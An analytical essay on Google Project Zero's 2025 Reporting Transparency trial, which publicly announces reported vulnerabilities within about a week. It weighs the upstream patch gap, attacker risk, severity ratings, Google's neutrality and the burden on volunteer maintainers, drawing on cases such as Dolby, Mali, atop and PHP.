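# Google Project Zero's 2025 Reporting Transparency trial and the reactions to it

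## What Project Zero changed in July 2025

Project Zero is a team of security researchers at Google who look for unknown flaws in widely used software and hardware, including Google's own. They report each flaw privately to the company or open-source project responsible for it, and publish the technical details later on a fixed timetable. On 29 July 2025, the team introduced a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of sending a private report, it now announces who received the report, which product has the flaw, and the deadline for fixing it. The team introduced the trial hoping that early notice would help fixes pass faster from component makers to the companies that ship those components in products.

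Google founded Project Zero in July 2014. Evans (2014) announced that the team aimed to reduce the number of people harmed by targeted attacks, such as a government breaking into an activist's phone through a "zero-day", a flaw for which no fix yet exists. Google would pay the researchers to do this full time, and they could examine any software that many people depended on. Evans also promised that the team would file every bug in an external database and report each one only to the software's vendor, meaning the company or project that makes it. These two promises still shape the arguments about the team.

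### From private report to publication

Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed technical description of the bug, with a notice of the deadline. It also files the description in its issue tracker, where at first only team members can read it. The description often comes with proof-of-concept code, a small program that triggers the bug to show that it is real. The team later "derestricts" the entry, the term Project Zero (2019) uses in an FAQ it has since updated, and anyone can then read all of it. Until then the bug is under embargo, meaning that the finder and the vendor both keep the details secret.

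A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder publishes a bug's details even if no fix exists. For more than a decade, Google's researchers worked without deadlines and let the vendor choose the date. They were unimpressed with the results, because many fixes took over six months and some never came. Up to 29 July 2025, Project Zero counted 2,131 bugs handled under deadlines, of which it had published 95 without a patch available to users. It has granted only ten exceptions, the best known for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

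The embargo excludes nearly everyone else, including companies whose own products contain the buggy code. Some of them ask Project Zero for the report, but the team declines by default. It also asks vendors not to share reports unnecessarily, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. The rest of Google doesn't see reports early either, unless Google is the vendor. So before the trial, a phone maker normally depended on its supplier to learn that a component was flawed.

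### Upstream and downstream

Dolby makes the Dolby Unified Decoder, a codec that turns compressed audio into sound. Samsung builds it into its Android phones, and Google builds it into its Pixel phones. Dolby is the upstream vendor, and Samsung and Google's Pixel division are downstream dependents because they ship Dolby's component inside their own products. When the decoder has a bug, Dolby can write the fix, but the phone makers have to deliver it to their users, who keep running the old version until then.

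Project Zero (2026) describes in some detail how long that took for one bug. The team reported the bug, a flaw in Dolby's decoder, to Dolby on 26 June 2025 and later used it in a working attack on a Pixel 9. The first fixed copies went to ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, on 18 September. Pixel told the team that it received its copy from Dolby only on 8 October. Samsung became the first phone maker to ship the fix, on 12 November, and Pixel followed on 5 January 2026.

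The *patch gap* is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a user's device. For Pixel owners, it began on 5 January, when the update came out, and ended when they installed it. When Willis, the head of Project Zero, announced the trial, he used the term *upstream patch gap* for an earlier interval, the time between an upstream vendor having a fix and downstream dependents building it into their products. For Pixel, this gap lasted 109 days counting from 18 September, or 89 days counting from the day Pixel received the fix. The other 20 days were spent getting the fix from Dolby to Pixel. Even in a well-documented case, then, the length of the gap depends on what "having a fix" means.

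Other Android phones may wait even longer. Mobile updates often need a carrier's approval, and Project Zero notes that some manufacturers provide security updates late or never. Google can avoid most of these delays for certain Android libraries by updating them directly through its app store, but it cannot do this for Dolby's decoder, which does not ship as part of Android.

### The 90+30 rule

The trial did not change the existing 90+30 timetable, which gave a vendor 90 days from the report to make a fix available to users. If the vendor met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people could install the update first. Otherwise, Project Zero published them on day 90.

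| Fix available | Details published | Time to install the fix before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | 30 days |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | 20 days |
| No fix by day 90, no grace period | Day 90 | None |

The first of these examples comes from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and the day-100 case comes from Willis (2021). That case depends on a grace period of up to 14 days, which a vendor had to request before the deadline. Project Zero granted it only if the vendor expected to ship a fix by day 104. The extra days came out of the 30 days users had to install the fix, so publication still fell on day 120. If a vendor produced its fix on day 100 without a grace period, the details would already have been public for ten days. For bugs that attackers were already using, vendors had seven days to produce a fix, with a possible grace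 period of three days.

For a component like Dolby's, the 30 days could run out before phone makers had done anything. Project Zero published the decoder bug on 15 October 2025, treating the adoption period as over. The Pixel team had received the fix one week earlier, and it had not yet reached any Android phone.

The rule had changed several times before. At first Project Zero published after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor released a fix. In February 2015 Google (2015) added the 14-day grace period and moved deadlines that fell on a weekend or US public holiday to the next working day. For 2020 the team tried "Full 90", under which it published details on day 90 whether the fix had taken 20 days or 90, so a faster fix gave users more time to update (Willis, 2020). Vendors did not speed up much, and they still objected that details came out before most users had patched. The team therefore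 made the 30 days for patching explicit in 2021. Willis thought then that the periods would probably shrink to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but 90+30 was still in force when the trial began. Project Zero replaced 90+30 on 13 November 2026 with a policy that Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*. Under this policy, it publishes X days after the report, whether or not the bug is fixed, with X starting at 90.

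### What the early notice contains

Project Zero posts the notices on a public tracking page, which it promised to update weekly. Each notice is one row in a table. The row for the Dolby bug gave a reference number, the recipient (Dolby), the product (Dolby Unified Decoder), the date of the report (27 June 2025, a day later than in the team's later account) and the date the 90 days would end (25 September). The last column, which recorded whether the vendor had requested a grace period, showed that Dolby had not.

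The notice includes no other information. Willis promised to withhold technical details, proof-of-concept code and anything else that would "materially assist discovery" until the deadline. The rows also have no severity rating, so a reader cannot tell a bug that lets a stranger take over a phone from a much less serious one. The product name is not always specific either. "Windows" covers an entire operating system, whereas "Dolby Unified Decoder" refers to a single component.

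The trial also covered Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding bugs that Google DeepMind and Project Zero built together. Big Sleep first found a real-world vulnerability in November 2024, according to *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025). It has its own public issue tracker, and its notices are slightly more informative than Project Zero's. When Google listed 20 unfixed bugs that Big Sleep had found in software including the Redis database and a JavaScript engine, it withheld the details but gave each bug's impact as low, medium or high, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*.

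The one-week interval is less strict than the first headlines suggested. After questions from the Australian technology site iTnews, Project Zero changed its announcement to say "within approximately one week". In *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, iTnews reports that Google spokesperson Carrie Jones said the timing depends on time zones and publication reviews, and that a report arriving after a week's cut-off will take slightly longer to appear.

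### The first six entries and what became of them

The trial started on 29 July 2025 but covered bugs reported since 1 June, so Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) already listed six bugs that day, the newest reported 12 days earlier and the oldest 40. Two were in Microsoft Windows, both reported on 17 July with a deadline of 15 October. One was the Dolby bug, and the other three were in BigWave, a Google product, with deadlines on 17 and 19 September.

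BigWave is hardware on the Pixel's main chip that speeds up the decoding of AV1 video. Few outsiders probably knew this until Project Zero (2026) explained it the following January, after using a bug in BigWave's driver (the software that controls the hardware) for the second half of the Pixel attack. In The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week of reporting*, the journalist Alexander Martin described BigWave only as "what appears to be an internal Google product".

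On launch day the page had two tables, one for open reports and an empty one for fixed reports. Project Zero later added a third for overdue reports, and an entry now moves between them as follows:

- A new report goes into the open table, with its deadline.
- If the vendor fixes the bug, the entry moves to the fixed table, which gives the date of the fix and the number of days it took. Reports that end without a fix because the vendor considers the behaviour intended, or declines to change it, go there too. Under 90+30, the link to the full report could stay closed for up to 30 more days.
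- If the deadline passes without a fix, the entry moves to the overdue table and stays there until a fix arrives. Then it joins the fixed table like any other.

All six original entries have moved to the fixed table. Dolby's moved there directly after 83 days. Microsoft fixed both Windows bugs on 28 October, 103 days after the reports. The BigWave entries were still in the overdue table when Project Zero updated the page in November 2025, and moved to the fixed table only after Google shipped a fix on 5 January 2026. By then they were 199 to 201 days old, according to Project Zero's archived list for 2025. The layout has hardly changed since, although Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) no longer has the column for grace periods.

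The fixed table has one more column, which bears most directly on the upstream patch gap. It gives the earliest date on which the team knows a device in ordinary use had the fix. At launch the column's heading was "Date First User Device Protected", but Project Zero soon changed it to the more accurate "First Known User Device Protected". For Windows this date is the same as the date of the fix, because Microsoft sends updates to users itself. Samsung had a fix for a bug in its image codecs on 7 October 2025, but the first device known to have it, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it on 28 October. Many other entries have "Unknown" in this column.

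Subtracting the fix date from the date in this column gives the wait for the first device to get the fix, which can be very different from the wait for most devices. In the Dolby row both dates are 18 September 2025, the day the first fixed copies went to ChromeOS, so the calculated delay is zero days. But the bug stayed unfixed on Samsung's phones for another 55 days and on Google's for another 109.

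## The case for announcing bugs early

Dolby had fixed its decoder weeks before Samsung and Google gave the fix to their phone users, and Project Zero wants to shorten delays of this kind. Willis reasons that a patch passed from one vendor to another doesn't protect users until it is installed on their devices. Much of the delay occurs between the two vendors, and the second often doesn't know that a fix is coming. If Project Zero announces the bug, the second vendor can ask its supplier about the fix, set aside time to test it, and complain if it is late, which should get the fix to users sooner.

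Willis presents only the first part of this argument as something the team has seen. He reports that as the team turned to chipsets and their drivers, it noticed that the upstream patch gap "significantly extends the vulnerability lifecycle", though he gives no figures. He explicitly describes the rest as a hope that suppliers and their customers will communicate better and that faster patches will follow. To connect the two, he assumes, without documenting it, that downstream companies lack warning. If they already have it, the notices can't do much for them.

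### Delay and ignorance

There is good evidence for the delay. In June and July 2022, Project Zero reported five exploitable bugs in the driver for Mali, an ARM graphics processor used in many Android phones. ARM fixed them in July and August, listed them on its security page and published the corrected source code (Beer, 2022). By mid-September, Project Zero had also published its reports. Yet in November, all of the team's test devices with a Mali processor were still vulnerable, and no downstream security bulletin mentioned the bugs. The affected phone makers included Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo.

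The Mali case is a very clear example of the upstream patch gap, but it counts against the idea that phone makers were slow because they didn't know about the bugs. Anyone could have read about them from August onward. An announcement in June would have given phone makers a few more weeks to prepare, but they went more than two months without shipping a finished fix that was available to them.

Delivering a patch can take much longer than writing it, even when no second company is involved. Ryan Schoen of Project Zero examined 75 bugs in three open-source browser projects, where outsiders can see when a patch enters the code. Developers took an average of 8.8 days from the report to the public patch, and another 37.3 days to release a version containing it. For WebKit, Apple's browser engine, the averages were 11.6 and 61.1 days. So pressing these developers to write patches faster would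 save little time.

The best evidence that downstream companies lack warning comes from Linux. Companies such as Canonical and Red Hat package the Linux kernel with other software into complete operating systems, called distributions. In May 2026 a commenter in *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, quoted the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman on why the kernel team doesn't warn distributions. The team isn't allowed to notify anyone "ahead of time", he wrote, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything. He said this was the only arrangement that legal and government agencies had agreed to.

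A warning that contains no details could still help a company plan its own updates. The Record gives the examples of PC makers that time their firmware updates to go out with Windows updates, and of app developers that embed Windows components. In a Hacker News thread about the trial, one commenter hoped that slow-moving companies would start planning before a release instead of after it. Another agreed that a warning would help with planning but doubted that it would change the timeline much, since every downstream company has its own release cycle. I expect both are right, but for different companies. A phone maker that ships updates monthly might get a fix into an earlier update if it had already booked its testers, but one that ships them twice a year might gain nothing.

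Willis accepts that the notices will do little for vendors with no downstream ecosystem, and may bring them "unwelcome noise". He argues that these vendors now account for a minority of the bugs Project Zero reports, and that having one simple rule for everyone is worth the inconvenience to them. Of the six bugs on the launch-day list, only the Dolby bug clearly had the kind of downstream ecosystem he describes, since Microsoft and Google could deliver the other five fixes themselves. Six bugs are too few to contradict Willis, but they illustrate his argument poorly.

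### Why Project Zero tells everyone

Project Zero objects to sharing bug reports privately with selected companies, such as emailing Samsung about a Dolby bug, because of the risk of leaks and delays and the "inconsistent criteria for inclusion". Someone has to choose who gets a report, and the companies left out have users too. The team applies the same reasoning to its own employer. It admits that it is tempted to give Google's products a head start on bugs in other companies' software, and that not doing so is somewhat awkward at work, but it prefers to set the same expectations for everyone.

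Microsoft's experience illustrates the worry about leaks. Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives security companies that sign non-disclosure agreements details of flaws in its products, usually two weeks before it releases the patches. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software on a large scale. Microsoft investigated whether a leak from the program was responsible and then restricted what Chinese companies receive, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government now get a general written description without proof-of-concept code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

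A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested, as a compromise, that Project Zero send its announcements to a mailing list for trusted downstream companies. Leaks would matter little, because a leaked announcement would reveal only what Project Zero now publishes anyway. Choosing the members would be a bigger problem. Dolby presumably knows which companies license its decoder, but Project Zero may not, and it would also have to decide which of them to trust. Any company can read a public page, including those that nobody would have thought to invite.

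Private lists exist, and some work well. One of them, linux-distros, serves the security teams of operating system distributors. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* requires anyone who finds a kernel bug to tell the kernel's security team first and wait for the fix before telling the list. The list also keeps bugs secret only briefly. Cascardo (2022), in *Re: linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, quotes a message in which the developer Jason Donenfeld refers to a 14-day disclosure policy and values the list partly because it stops bugs from staying secret forever. Project Zero could therefore hardly use such a list in the first week of a 90-day embargo.

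Once a fix exists, however, private sharing can do more than a row on the public tracking page, which contains no fix. On the oss-sec mailing list in June 2026, a member of one open-source project wrote that it sends advance notice of embargoed bugs to linux-distros and to about 100 organisations. Distributors then add the fixes to their own copies of the code so they can release patched packages when the project publishes its advisory. The public sees almost no upstream patch gap for those distributors, because users can get the fix on the day they hear of the bug.

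The two methods can work together. Dolby can still send phone makers its patch and schedule, and Project Zero hopes that a public notice will prompt phone makers to ask for them. This is slightly at odds with the team's request that vendors not pass its reports on unnecessarily, but a phone maker mostly needs the patch and a delivery date, which Dolby can provide without sharing the report.

### What was new about the dates

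Willis also argued that the trial would help researchers and the public track how long a fix takes to reach a user's device after the first report. One commenter in the Hacker News thread found this confusing, because Project Zero already published the report date with a bug's details.

The commenter was right about the report date, but the trial let people see it sooner. Under the old practice, they would have learned of the Dolby bug when Project Zero published it on 15 October 2025. Instead, they could read about it on 29 July, 78 days earlier and 51 days before the first fixed copies went out. Outsiders could therefore follow the bug while there was still time to ask Dolby or a phone maker about it.

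The other new feature was the column for the first device known to have the fix. Willis didn't include it in his list of what the team would share, which may explain the confusion. On its *reporting transparency 2025* page, Project Zero also promises updates until vendors have fixed every bug the team reported in 2025. Someone studying slow patches would otherwise have to search security bulletins from many phone makers, and would find no bulletin for a fix that never arrived.

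### The argument from pressure

The commenter who proposed the mailing list suspected that Project Zero's real goal was to put more pressure on upstream vendors. Willis doesn't give this as the goal, though he expected more public attention to unfixed bugs. But pressure is central to the team's defence of its deadlines. A vendor that believes nobody else knows about a bug has no reason to hurry, but attackers often find or buy the same bugs. Beer heard from several sources that the Mali bugs matched ones already for sale.

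Project Zero reported in July 2025 that vendors had fixed 95.5% of its 2,131 bugs under deadline. For the period since grace periods began in February 2015, the figure was 96.9% of 1,927 bugs. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, leaving 60 that the team published without a patch. These rates are high, but they haven't risen since January 2020, when Willis gave a figure of 97.7%. They are also a poor measure of the upstream patch gap, since the Dolby bug counts as fixed on day 83, when no Android phone had the fix.

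Speed is a better test than the share of deadlines met. Schoen found that vendors took 52 days on average to fix Project Zero's bugs in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. The decline was uneven:

| Vendor | Average days to fix, 2019 (bugs) | Average days to fix, 2021 (bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 53 (17) |
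| Linux | 32 (12) | 15 (5) |
| Others | 63 (54) | 29 (14) |
| All | 67 (199) | 52 (63) |

Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the team's choice of targets affects the averages. The large improvement among "Others", for instance, may only mean that the team examined different companies' products. The 90-day deadline also applied throughout these years, so the decline isn't evidence of how vendors would have behaved without it. Project Zero avoids the problem of changing targets with another example, in which one vendor responded 40% faster to bugs in the same product over seven years. But it doesn't name the vendor, and many other things can change at a company in seven years.

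Vendors may also have sped up partly by delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported. Project Zero acknowledges in its FAQ that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, and it hopes more researchers will set deadlines so that vendors have to invest in fixing everything promptly. Vendors consulted on the team's 2026 policy warned that an overly aggressive deadline would make them fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet it. The team responded by tightening the deadline gradually, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

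I think deadlines probably make vendors faster, mainly because Google's researchers saw slow fixes when they worked without them. But all of this evidence concerns deadlines, and a notice is a much weaker threat. If a vendor misses a deadline, attackers can read the details of an unfixed bug, whereas a notice exposes the vendor only to questions and some embarrassment. The notice also names the upstream vendor. The tracking page listed Dolby from the first day, but the Dolby row did not mention Samsung. Public pressure may therefore make Dolby write its patch sooner without making Samsung ship it sooner.

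### The supporters

Several security specialists liked the notices because they put pressure on vendors. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the push for vendors to patch quickly, but had "mixed feelings" because the notices don't give severity and Google competes with some of the companies they name. The security consultant Lee Barney told iTnews that the policy would put pressure on manufacturers as well as vendors, and praised Google for using its "soft power". But he thought lasting change across supply chains would also need stronger regulation, such as Australia's new Cyber Security Act for internet-connected devices.

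Three of the four editors who commented on the trial in a newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation, supported it, and the fourth was undecided. One called the trial "slightly underhanded" but the right thing to do. Another pointed out that companies could no longer claim that nobody had informed them. This is the best reason to expect some pressure on downstream companies too, since a phone maker that ignores a public notice has a weaker excuse if customers later ask why the fix took so long.

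One supporter on Hacker News compared the notices to an old habit among security researchers, who post the name of a flawed product with a hash of their unpublished report (a short string that works like a fingerprint of the file). The hash doesn't reveal the report, but when the researcher publishes it later, anyone can check that it is the same file. The comparison is a fair answer to people who found the trial alarming, because researchers were already announcing bugs without explaining them. Project Zero's notices have no hash, so readers have to trust that the team has a report, though few would doubt that it does.

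Another commenter said that if Project Zero announced a bug in an internet-facing product, customers could immediately put it behind a firewall. A sceptic asked what service could be important enough to expose to the internet yet easy to cut off. A third person replied that some companies would give up some functionality to avoid a break-in. That seems plausible for a company running a specialised server, but less so if the notice lists only "Windows". Phone owners also can't put a phone's audio decoder behind a firewall.

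Customers of any product could also use a notice to ask their vendor about the patch, as long as they know what the product contains. The owner of a Galaxy phone, for example, would have had to know that Samsung used Dolby's decoder before the entry on the tracking page could lead them to ask.

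## The case against announcing bugs early

Attackers, like phone makers, can learn from the tracking page that a supplier's component has a bug. One Hacker News commenter thought the trial made sense but worried about open-source projects, where it is hard to keep a bug completely secret. Many people have to know about the fix, and they sometimes have to change other public code before they can release it.

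### What an attacker learns

Another commenter illustrated the danger with libpng, a stable open-source library for decoding PNG images that researchers had studied closely. Its developers made 41 changes, or commits, to the main copy of the code between 1 May and 29 July 2025. At least 25 involved only documentation, release work or the build system, so at most 16 could have fixed a security bug. If Project Zero had announced a libpng bug on 1 May, an attacker would have had to check at most 16 commits over three months. The commenter thought a dedicated team could easily do that and then race to build an attack before users had the fix.

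Without a notice, an attacker could still read libpng's public commits, but would have to do the same for every other library they might want to attack, and would usually find no security fix. The tracking page could narrow the search further because it also gives the date of each fix. Libpng averaged little more than one code commit a week, so an attacker who knew roughly when the fix went in might have only one or two to examine.

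All six bugs on the launch-day list were in proprietary products, so the example was hypothetical at the time. Project Zero has since reported bugs in similar libraries. Its 2026 tracking page includes Cisco's video codec openh264 and the font library FreeType, whose developers fixed four bugs, each within four days of the report. Project Zero takes about a week to post a notice, so some of these fixes were probably public before the notices were. Anyone reading the notices would have had only a few recent commits to check. The team didn't know when the fixes first reached any user's device, so products containing FreeType may still have lacked them.

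Project Zero replies in its FAQ that announcing a bug's existence usually isn't equivalent to disclosing its details. It argues that all sufficiently complex software has vulnerabilities, so hearing that someone has reported one in "the Android media server" isn't "materially useful information for an attacker". It wrote most of this answer before the trial, when it wasn't announcing pending fixes.

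The media server is a convenient example because it is a large target that any competent attacker would already assume has bugs. An attacker would also learn almost nothing from a Project Zero notice about Windows. But an attacker might reasonably doubt that libpng still has a serious bug after years of testing, and a notice would remove that doubt.

Project Zero also considers a public patch "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even if the developers don't mark it as a security fix, because attackers study patches. If attackers already study libpng's patches, the notice gives them little help. But the team says attackers have an incentive to study patches for "high-profile targets", and a notice could make an obscure library such a target for three months.

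A reader responding to Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) argued that an embargo message vague enough to give an AI no hint would be too vague to be worth sending. This argument goes too far for the Dolby notice. A phone maker could tell from the name "Dolby Unified Decoder" which supplier to call, but an attacker would still have had to find the bug in a closed-source program. The argument is stronger for open-source libraries, because an attacker can read the source code and watch for the fix.

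In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, advises maintainers to be careful with vague teasers, which "invite people to go looking". It recommends announcing only the date of a coming security release, and never the component, the symptom or the affected versions. By that standard, the notices about FreeType resemble an announcement FreeType might make itself, except that they can appear almost three months before a fix. The notices about Apple's "Image Codecs" break the rule because they name one part of a much larger system.

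Open-source developers could keep their fixes out of public view until release day, but this is inconvenient. The PHP Foundation recommends using a temporary private copy of the project on GitHub, but the project's automated tests don't run in that copy. The commenter who used the libpng example pointed out that everyone downstream would then have to build and release the fix within a day or two.

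### The warnings about atop and PHP

On 25 March 2025, the blogger behind Rachel by the Bay advised readers to uninstall atop, a program for monitoring Linux systems, without explaining why. She published a second post with more detail the next day. Solar Designer (2025), in *atop*, forwarded the second post to a security mailing list and noted that the earlier "vague warning" had already reached several technology news sites.

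By its own account, the company Bismuth tested whether its AI bug-finding tool could find the flaw despite the vagueness, and the tool found a matching bug in atop's code in ten minutes. Bismuth emailed the maintainer on the evening of 26 March. He committed a fix on 29 March and released it on 5 April, so an attacker with a similar tool would have had about ten days before users could install the new version.

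Bismuth may have had more to go on than a bare warning, so its find may not show that a warning alone is enough. It announced the find in *Problems with the heap*, a discussion of the blogger's second post. The title alone shows that the bug involved the heap, an area of memory where programs store data. Project Zero's notices don't give the type of bug, and Windows or an Apple framework contains far more code than atop.

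AI tools have improved a great deal since then. Willison (2026) describes what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler. About ten minutes after a patch went up for discussion, someone was probing his website for the flaw. Madhavapeddy has also shown that a slight hint can be enough for his own AI agents to find a bug, and he doubts that open-source embargoes can continue in their present form.

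The probes followed a patch, which reveals far more than a notice does. His experiments with hints are closer to Project Zero's practice, though a hint about the nature of a flaw is still more useful than the name of a product. Cheap AI also weakens the objection in one respect, because an attacker who can afford to run agents on every popular library doesn't need a notice from Project Zero to pick one. Notices therefore matter most to attackers who have to choose their targets.

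Project Zero's broader defence may be weakening because attacks are getting easier to develop. It argues that even publishing the full details of a few unfixed bugs helps attackers little, because turning a report into a practical attack takes substantial further work, and anyone able to do that work could usually find another bug to use. If so, a notice without those details should help them even less. But Willison quotes the security firm Calif, which said in September 2026 that it had used AI to find a bug in the messaging app WeChat and write its first working attack in about two days.

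The following month, news of two critical flaws in PHP got out before the fixes did. Willison also quotes the PHP Foundation's account of what happened:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers begin circulating online, with a wrong severity score and release time but no technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release and moves it forward by a day |
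| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif, which had reported the flaws, mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's new release time for the fixes |

For about five hours, the public had roughly the information in a Project Zero notice, plus an incorrect severity score. The video then revealed a few more details, and the Foundation thinks it sped up the development of working attacks. Five hours is too short to show what attackers would do if they had only a notice for 90 days.

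The PHP case also differs because a fix already existed. Constantin (2026) writes in *A structural failure* that Linux distributors were preparing it for their users when the news leaked. The company Chainguard shipped it before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, considers that the wrong decision. When Project Zero posts a notice, the vendor has usually had the report for about a week, so there is often no fix to leak.

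Attackers may not have needed the leak. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded one four days before the patches. That would be about three days before the identifiers began circulating. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks to justify the early release, but Barnes argues that those reports don't hold up. If Amazon was right, though, someone already knew of a flaw while it was still secret, and that risk is Project Zero's usual reason for not trusting secrecy.

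The evidence that several people can find the same bug is firmer. At least two security firms, Wiz and Calif, reported the PHP flaws in 2026, and a PHP developer had noticed one of them in 2024. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures involving several parties, because finders using AI are examining the same basic code. If she's right, a notice will more often concern a bug that others have already found, though it could still attract attackers who haven't found it.

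### Alarm without severity

Schneier objected that the missing severity ratings could "easily cause unnecessary panic". The atop warning had already caused something similar. One Hacker News commenter said it led to uninformed speculation, accusations and harassment of the developers. Another complained of spending hours uninstalling atop from hundreds of systems that the bug wouldn't have put at risk. An attacker could exploit the bug only if they could already run a program on the same computer.

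The first of these commenters feared that Project Zero's policy would routinely cause the same trouble. The blogger had calmed people by publishing details the next day, but Project Zero would keep them secret for months. Meanwhile, strangers would go through every commit and ask the maintainers whether it fixed the announced bug. Another commenter replied that the people who harass maintainers deserve most of the blame, which is fair, but the maintainers would still lose time answering them.

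The comparison has limits. The blogger told people to uninstall atop immediately, while Project Zero just adds a row to a table without recommending any action. On 3 November 2026, the page listed 44 open reports whose deadlines hadn't passed, including 30 for Apple's image codecs and image frameworks. One more bug in Apple's image software probably wouldn't be news in the way a single warning from a trusted blogger is.

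When Willis announced Project Zero's trial, he hoped that people in the industry no longer found the existence of vulnerabilities surprising or alarming, though he expected the notices to create noise for some vendors. A commenter predicted that the publicity would stress companies more than the notices would help them, and that pressure from those companies would probably end the trial. Project Zero kept the notices when it replaced 90+30 in November 2026.

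Adding a severity rating to early announcements could help customers ignore minor bugs and press vendors about serious ones. But attackers could also use the ratings to choose which bugs to look for, especially in small open-source libraries. Ratings don't necessarily keep people calm, either. The PHP flaws first circulated with the maximum score of 10.0, when the correct score was 9.2. Six weeks later, in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), Irei was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

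Big Sleep's low, medium and high labels seem a reasonable compromise for large products, where an attacker would still have a lot of code to search. For a small library like libpng, the labels would mainly help attackers decide whether a bug was worth looking for.

### A Google list of other companies' bugs

Schneier's other complaint was that Google isn't neutral. When its researchers find and publicise bugs in competitors' products, people may lose confidence in those products, which benefits Google. The trial worsens this problem because Google now names a competitor before the competitor has had much time to fix the bug.

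A reader of Schneier's blog replied that half of the first bugs on the list were in Google products. The reader was right, as three of the six were in BigWave, and argued that holding Google to the same standard is critical to Project Zero's credibility. The 2026 page gives a fuller picture. As of 3 November, its entries break down as follows, with Samsung's phone and chip divisions counted together:

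| Maker | Open | Fixed | Overdue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Apple | 33 | 11 | 0 | 44 |
| Samsung | 3 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| All others | 5 | 30 | 0 | 35 |
| All | 44 | 57 | 6 | 107 |

Google made only 13% of the products in these reports, but five of the six overdue bugs were in its own products, one in Android and four in Pixel phones. The two oldest had been open for 231 days. Overdue bugs are the most embarrassing measure on the page, so if Google wanted to use it to embarrass competitors, it has worked poorly.

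A list can mislead readers even if it treats every vendor equally, because Project Zero chooses which products to examine. Three quarters of the open reports were for Apple, which competes with Google in phones. Someone skimming the page might conclude that Apple's software was unusually insecure, when the team may just have spent the autumn on image software. It sent Apple nine reports on 30 October alone. None of Apple's bugs was overdue, and the company had fixed 11.

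The overdue bugs are good evidence that Project Zero doesn't hide Google's failures, but they don't resolve Schneier's concern about what the team looks for. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how the team chooses its targets, which the tracking page doesn't show. Bug counts are therefore a poor way to compare companies' security.

### Volunteers and the public countdown

One commenter who worried about crowds of amateur bug hunters gave the example of a hypothetical warning about FFmpeg, an open-source audio and video library. FFmpeg's developers had a public dispute with Google in November 2025, over who should fix bugs, not over early announcements. Google's AI tool Big Sleep had reported a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. The developers objected that a very rich company was using AI to find obscure bugs and leaving volunteers to fix them.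 They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

Project Zero's standing answer to requests for help is that it already helps maintainers fix bugs. According to its FAQ, it often suggests a patch, and it works with maintainers on more complex bugs. It also says its researchers are always available to check a fix, and have several times found that a first attempt was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. This helps, but the team doesn't promise a patch with every report, and maintainers still have to test and release whatever it suggests.

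The 90-day countdown was years older than the July 2025 policy, though some coverage of the FFmpeg dispute wrongly said the policy had created it. The trial only made the countdown visible from about the first week. Without a public notice, FFmpeg's volunteers would have had the same bug to fix, but fewer people would have known they were working on it.

The maintainer of libxslt, an open-source library for transforming XML documents, stepped down before the trial began, so the notices can't have caused his departure. But he did complain about Project Zero, saying he thought it unlikely that anyone would maintain libxslt again, especially with the team "breathing down the necks of volunteers". When a commenter brought this up in the discussion of the trial, another replied that the bugs exist whether or not Google reports them, and that finding them helps the project. A third accepted this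 but added that a report doesn't help a project if it makes the only maintainer quit.

The number of reports is a problem even without publicity. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in August 2026 that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three quarters contained something that needed attention, so he couldn't ignore them.

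The PHP Foundation tells maintainers that they decide the timeline and "do not owe anyone heroics". Project Zero's deadlines take part of that decision away from them. The team argues in its defence that attackers won't wait for volunteers either. That is a good reason to fix a serious bug quickly, but it's less convincing for a bug in an old game format that hardly anyone uses, unless an attacker can get other people's software to open such a file.

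PHP's experience shows how repairs can stall without a deadline. After a developer noticed one of the two flaws in 2024, the security team considered several repairs. One would have broken existing programs, another risked letting attackers crash servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions. According to Constantin, the small team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so the work stalled and restarted for months. After Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August 2026, PHP released fixes within 58 days.

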